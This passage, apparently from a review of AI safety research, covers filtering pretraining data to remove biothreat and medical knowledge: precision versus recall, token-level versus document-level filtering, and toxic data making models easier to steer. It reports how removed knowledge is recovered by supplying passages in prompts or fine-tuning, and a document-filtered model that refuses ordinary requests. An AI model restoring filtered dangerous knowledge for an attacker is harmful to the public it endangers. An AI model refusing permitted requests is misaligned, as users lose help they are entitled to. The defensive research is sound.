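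The team would train the same model on everything accepted at each threshold, and again on equal-sized samples from each set. Comparing the equal-sized samples would isolate the effect of precision, and comparing the full sets would show whether extra examples make up for extra mistakes. The team would use random conversations as a control. It could also use the loosest set to test a preference loss corrected for label errors, though such corrections usually assume that errors are unrelated to content, and complaints about refusals violate that assumption.

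Half of the runs should also remove personal requests and complaints about justified refusals. The results would support putting precision first if the strictest full set produced the best model, and recall first if the loosest did. If these two filters mattered more than the threshold, the main problem would be what to label rather than how strictly. Peng and colleagues' 572 corrected labels make that plausible. To limit judge bias, the team should test the models on questions with known answers and have people rate the replies to their own requests.

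## When extracted labels decide what a model must not learn

Developers also use extracted labels to find and remove text that a model should not learn from, such as instructions for making a virus more dangerous. A false negative leaves dangerous text in the training set, and a false positive removes harmless text.

Suppose a crawl of one million documents includes 10,000 dangerous ones. A developer lowers the filter's threshold to raise its recall from 90% to 99%:

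| Recall | Dangerous documents left | Documents removed | Harmless ones removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99% | 100 | 19,800 | 9,900 | 50% |

Recall rises by only 9 points, but the amount of dangerous text left falls by a factor of ten. Removing the additional 900 dangerous documents also removes 8,900 harmless ones, about ten for each. These harmless documents make up under 1% of the crawl, and the developer can replace them with other text. But they will mostly be about related subjects. If all the harmless documents the filter discards come from a set of 40,000 on ordinary biology, it now discards about 25% of that set, up from 2.5%.

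Safety filters are often broader than this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and explicit content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their filter has two stages:

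1. A blocklist contains 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from research papers on dangerous topics. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents in chunks and removes any document with a chunk that scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This very low threshold favours recall.

The strict version skips the second stage and removes everything the blocklist flags. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final part that used more scientific text. A looser version added the classifier in the final part, which lowered the share removed there to 5.0%. All the models trained on the same amount of text.

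On a test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Both figures probably overstate its performance. More than a third of the test documents were on the dangerous topics, a far higher share than in a web crawl. When a language model judged about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, only about 11% were on those topics, so roughly eight of every nine web documents that the strict version removed were probably harmless. The recall figure comes mainly from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The only ordinary web documents labelled for the dangerous topics were ones the blocklist had already flagged, so the test couldn't detect dangerous web pages that the blocklist missed.

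The table shows accuracy on two versions of WMDP-Bio, a biothreat test, and on the general exam questions in MMLU. In the second version of WMDP-Bio, the model can't compare the answer options. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Looser in the final part | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

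Both filters removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version and nearly all of it on the other version. The differences between the two filters on the biothreat tests could be due to chance, so discarding the extra documents seems to have helped little. The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the looser one barely lowered it. But the blocklist's terms came from a collection that includes the papers behind the test questions, so the filters may work less well on dangerous biology that the test doesn't cover.

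In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but it cost too much to run on a whole training set, so they chose a much smaller fine-tuned model with an F1 of 0.94. They don't report the smaller model's precision and recall separately, or the share of text it removed.

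At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests didn't fall significantly. Adding the Sonnet classifier, the most accurate labeller, as a second check made the filter worse, and the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the invented ones they had used to measure the labellers' accuracy.

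### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A mostly harmless document can contain a dangerous paragraph, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep, because their models were too small to show any skill at dangerous tasks.

They produced the labels in four steps:

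1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude wrote a description of each feature and picked out the medical ones, which left about 600 after a quality check.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly (four standard deviations above the mean).
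3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", this labels the whole phrase instead of just the last word.
4. This process is too slow for a whole training set, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a cheaper classifier. It uses a small pair of language models that read the text in opposite directions, because the meaning of a word like "virus" can depend on what comes after it.

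They then used the labels in two ways. Masking leaves the medical tokens visible to the model but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also skips that training, and it replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens worked better than filtering whole documents, although the token classifier had a lower F1 (0.894) than the document classifier (0.941). When they trained 521-million-parameter models with a range of thresholds, token filtering reduced performance on biology less for the same reduction in performance on medicine. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but the token labels marked only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter leaves many medical passages in the training data.

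### Measuring the effect in compute

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown. They train a filtered model with a known amount of compute and measure its loss on medical text. They then use the loss curve of the unfiltered models to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

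If a filtered model trained with 100 units of compute predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 2, the slowdown is 50-fold.

The slowdown grew with model size across models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model in the series. With efficient training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

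Question-answering tests support the general result. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Those trained with token filtering gave correct written answers to health questions at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Scores fell slightly on biology and hardly changed on other subjects.

Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, masking was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

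### What labelling errors do

To test the effect of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had less additional effect. In ordinary training on noisy labels, by contrast, random errors largely cancel. A medical passage that the filter misses is correct, useful text, and nothing else in the training set cancels its effect.

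They recommend lowering the threshold so that a poor classifier removes nearly all the medical text, along with much of the rest. A large enough model can then learn the other subjects from what remains. In their experiment, stricter filtering gave a better balance between suppressing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as models grew, though it raised the loss on other subjects. But they varied the threshold of their best classifier, so they didn't test whether lowering it works with a poor one.

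Labels for whole sentences or documents take less work to produce than token labels. Classifiers trained on them were only slightly worse at marking tokens and still made effective filters.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, directly tested the effect of documents that a filter misses. They trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and hid a varying share of the Spanish stories from the filter. The models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly even when only a few Spanish stories got through.

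Their alternative keeps the labelled text but confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network reserved for the unwanted subject, which they erase after training. Text without a confident label can update the whole network, but unlabelled Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved part, so erasing it also removed much of what the model had learned from them. In a larger test on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, the method gave a better balance than filtering, but training took 6% more compute.

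### Losing related knowledge

Filters do most of their unintended damage to neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology.

One option is to label individual tokens instead of whole documents, but this doesn't always show a clear advantage. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models with 20% of the tokens removed, either individually or as whole documents. Token filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 3.04 and on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 1.27 and 0.44 for document filtering. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine. Token filtering removed more knowledge in this comparison, but wasn't clearly more selective.

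Another answer is to offer two models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could give the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with the missing knowledge trained back in. This works only if the company keeps control of the weights.

### Inferring the missing knowledge or getting it later

A model might infer what the filter removed by learning from the text that remains. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. Their classifier detects medical knowledge, which they say isn't quite the same as detecting text that improves medical ability, so it may miss influential passages that don't look medical. Filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn from the few examples that get through. The largest model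 with a reported size in any of these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend holds for the most capable models.

Someone can also supply the missing text in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biothreat questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models answered well. Filtered models resisted this attack when they also had circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. No combination of defences held when the attacker both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little.

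Estimates of how much fine-tuning restores the filtered knowledge vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat papers, more than ten times the fine-tuning that models with only later safeguards could withstand. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test, a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology. Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-parameter models needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering.

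The difference in what was measured probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on educational web pages and measured loss on medical papers, so a model could lower its loss quickly by learning how such papers are written. In the Wikipedia test, the fine-tuning text was similar in kind to the pretraining text, so the model had less style left to learn. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, where learning the style helps least. All these amounts are small compared with a pretraining run, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good text, not paying for compute.

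Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens by regularly training the model against some of the removed documents during pretraining. False positives do more harm with this method, because the model is trained to do badly on harmless text instead of just not being trained on it.

### When unwanted text makes a model easier to correct

Removing unwanted text can also make it harder to control a model's behaviour later. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models pretrained without toxic text wrote less of it but were worse at recognising it.

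Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus enough posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, to make up 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

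| Later treatment | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic at first but less toxic after every treatment, although the difference after fine-tuning was small. Strong steering also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. In the fairer comparison, weak steering on this model gave lower toxicity and damaged its predictions less than strong steering on the clean model did. Steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts, so correcting it has fewer side effects.

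O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to tendencies but not to knowledge. A model can produce abuse without drawing on any particular fact, and almost any collection of text contains rude language. A laboratory method appears in few documents, so removing those documents can remove the knowledge. This hypothesis is meant to reconcile the results, but they haven't tested it directly.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned the task poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the task is easy after token removal because the model only has to recognise unfamiliar words. Their small token-filtered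 models could tell medical text from other text, but were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse a whole subject, but would probably struggle to set different rules for different parts of it.
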